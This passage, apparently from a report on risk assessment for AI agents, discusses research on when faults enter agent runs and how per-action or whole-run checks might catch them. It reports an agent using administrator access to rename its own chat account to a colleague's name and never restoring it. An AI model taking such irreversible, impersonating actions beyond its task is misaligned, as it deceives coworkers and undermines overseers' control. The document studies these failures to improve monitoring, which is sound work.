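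A task's risk can also change after it starts. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The task looked routine, but the agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. It never restored the account's name, and returning the agent to its earlier state wouldn't have restored it either.

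Assessing each action separately would help here, because renaming an account in a shared system is a recognisable kind of change whatever the task. It would help less in Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, where only the earlier steps revealed the danger. A check needs access to the run's earlier steps to catch such cases.

The timing of faults is another reason to look at the whole run. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median delay before a fault became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An independent check of this evidence might have raised the risk tier in time, but Wang and colleagues did not test one. They also studied only failed runs, so their results can't show how often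 an ordinary task becomes dangerous partway through.
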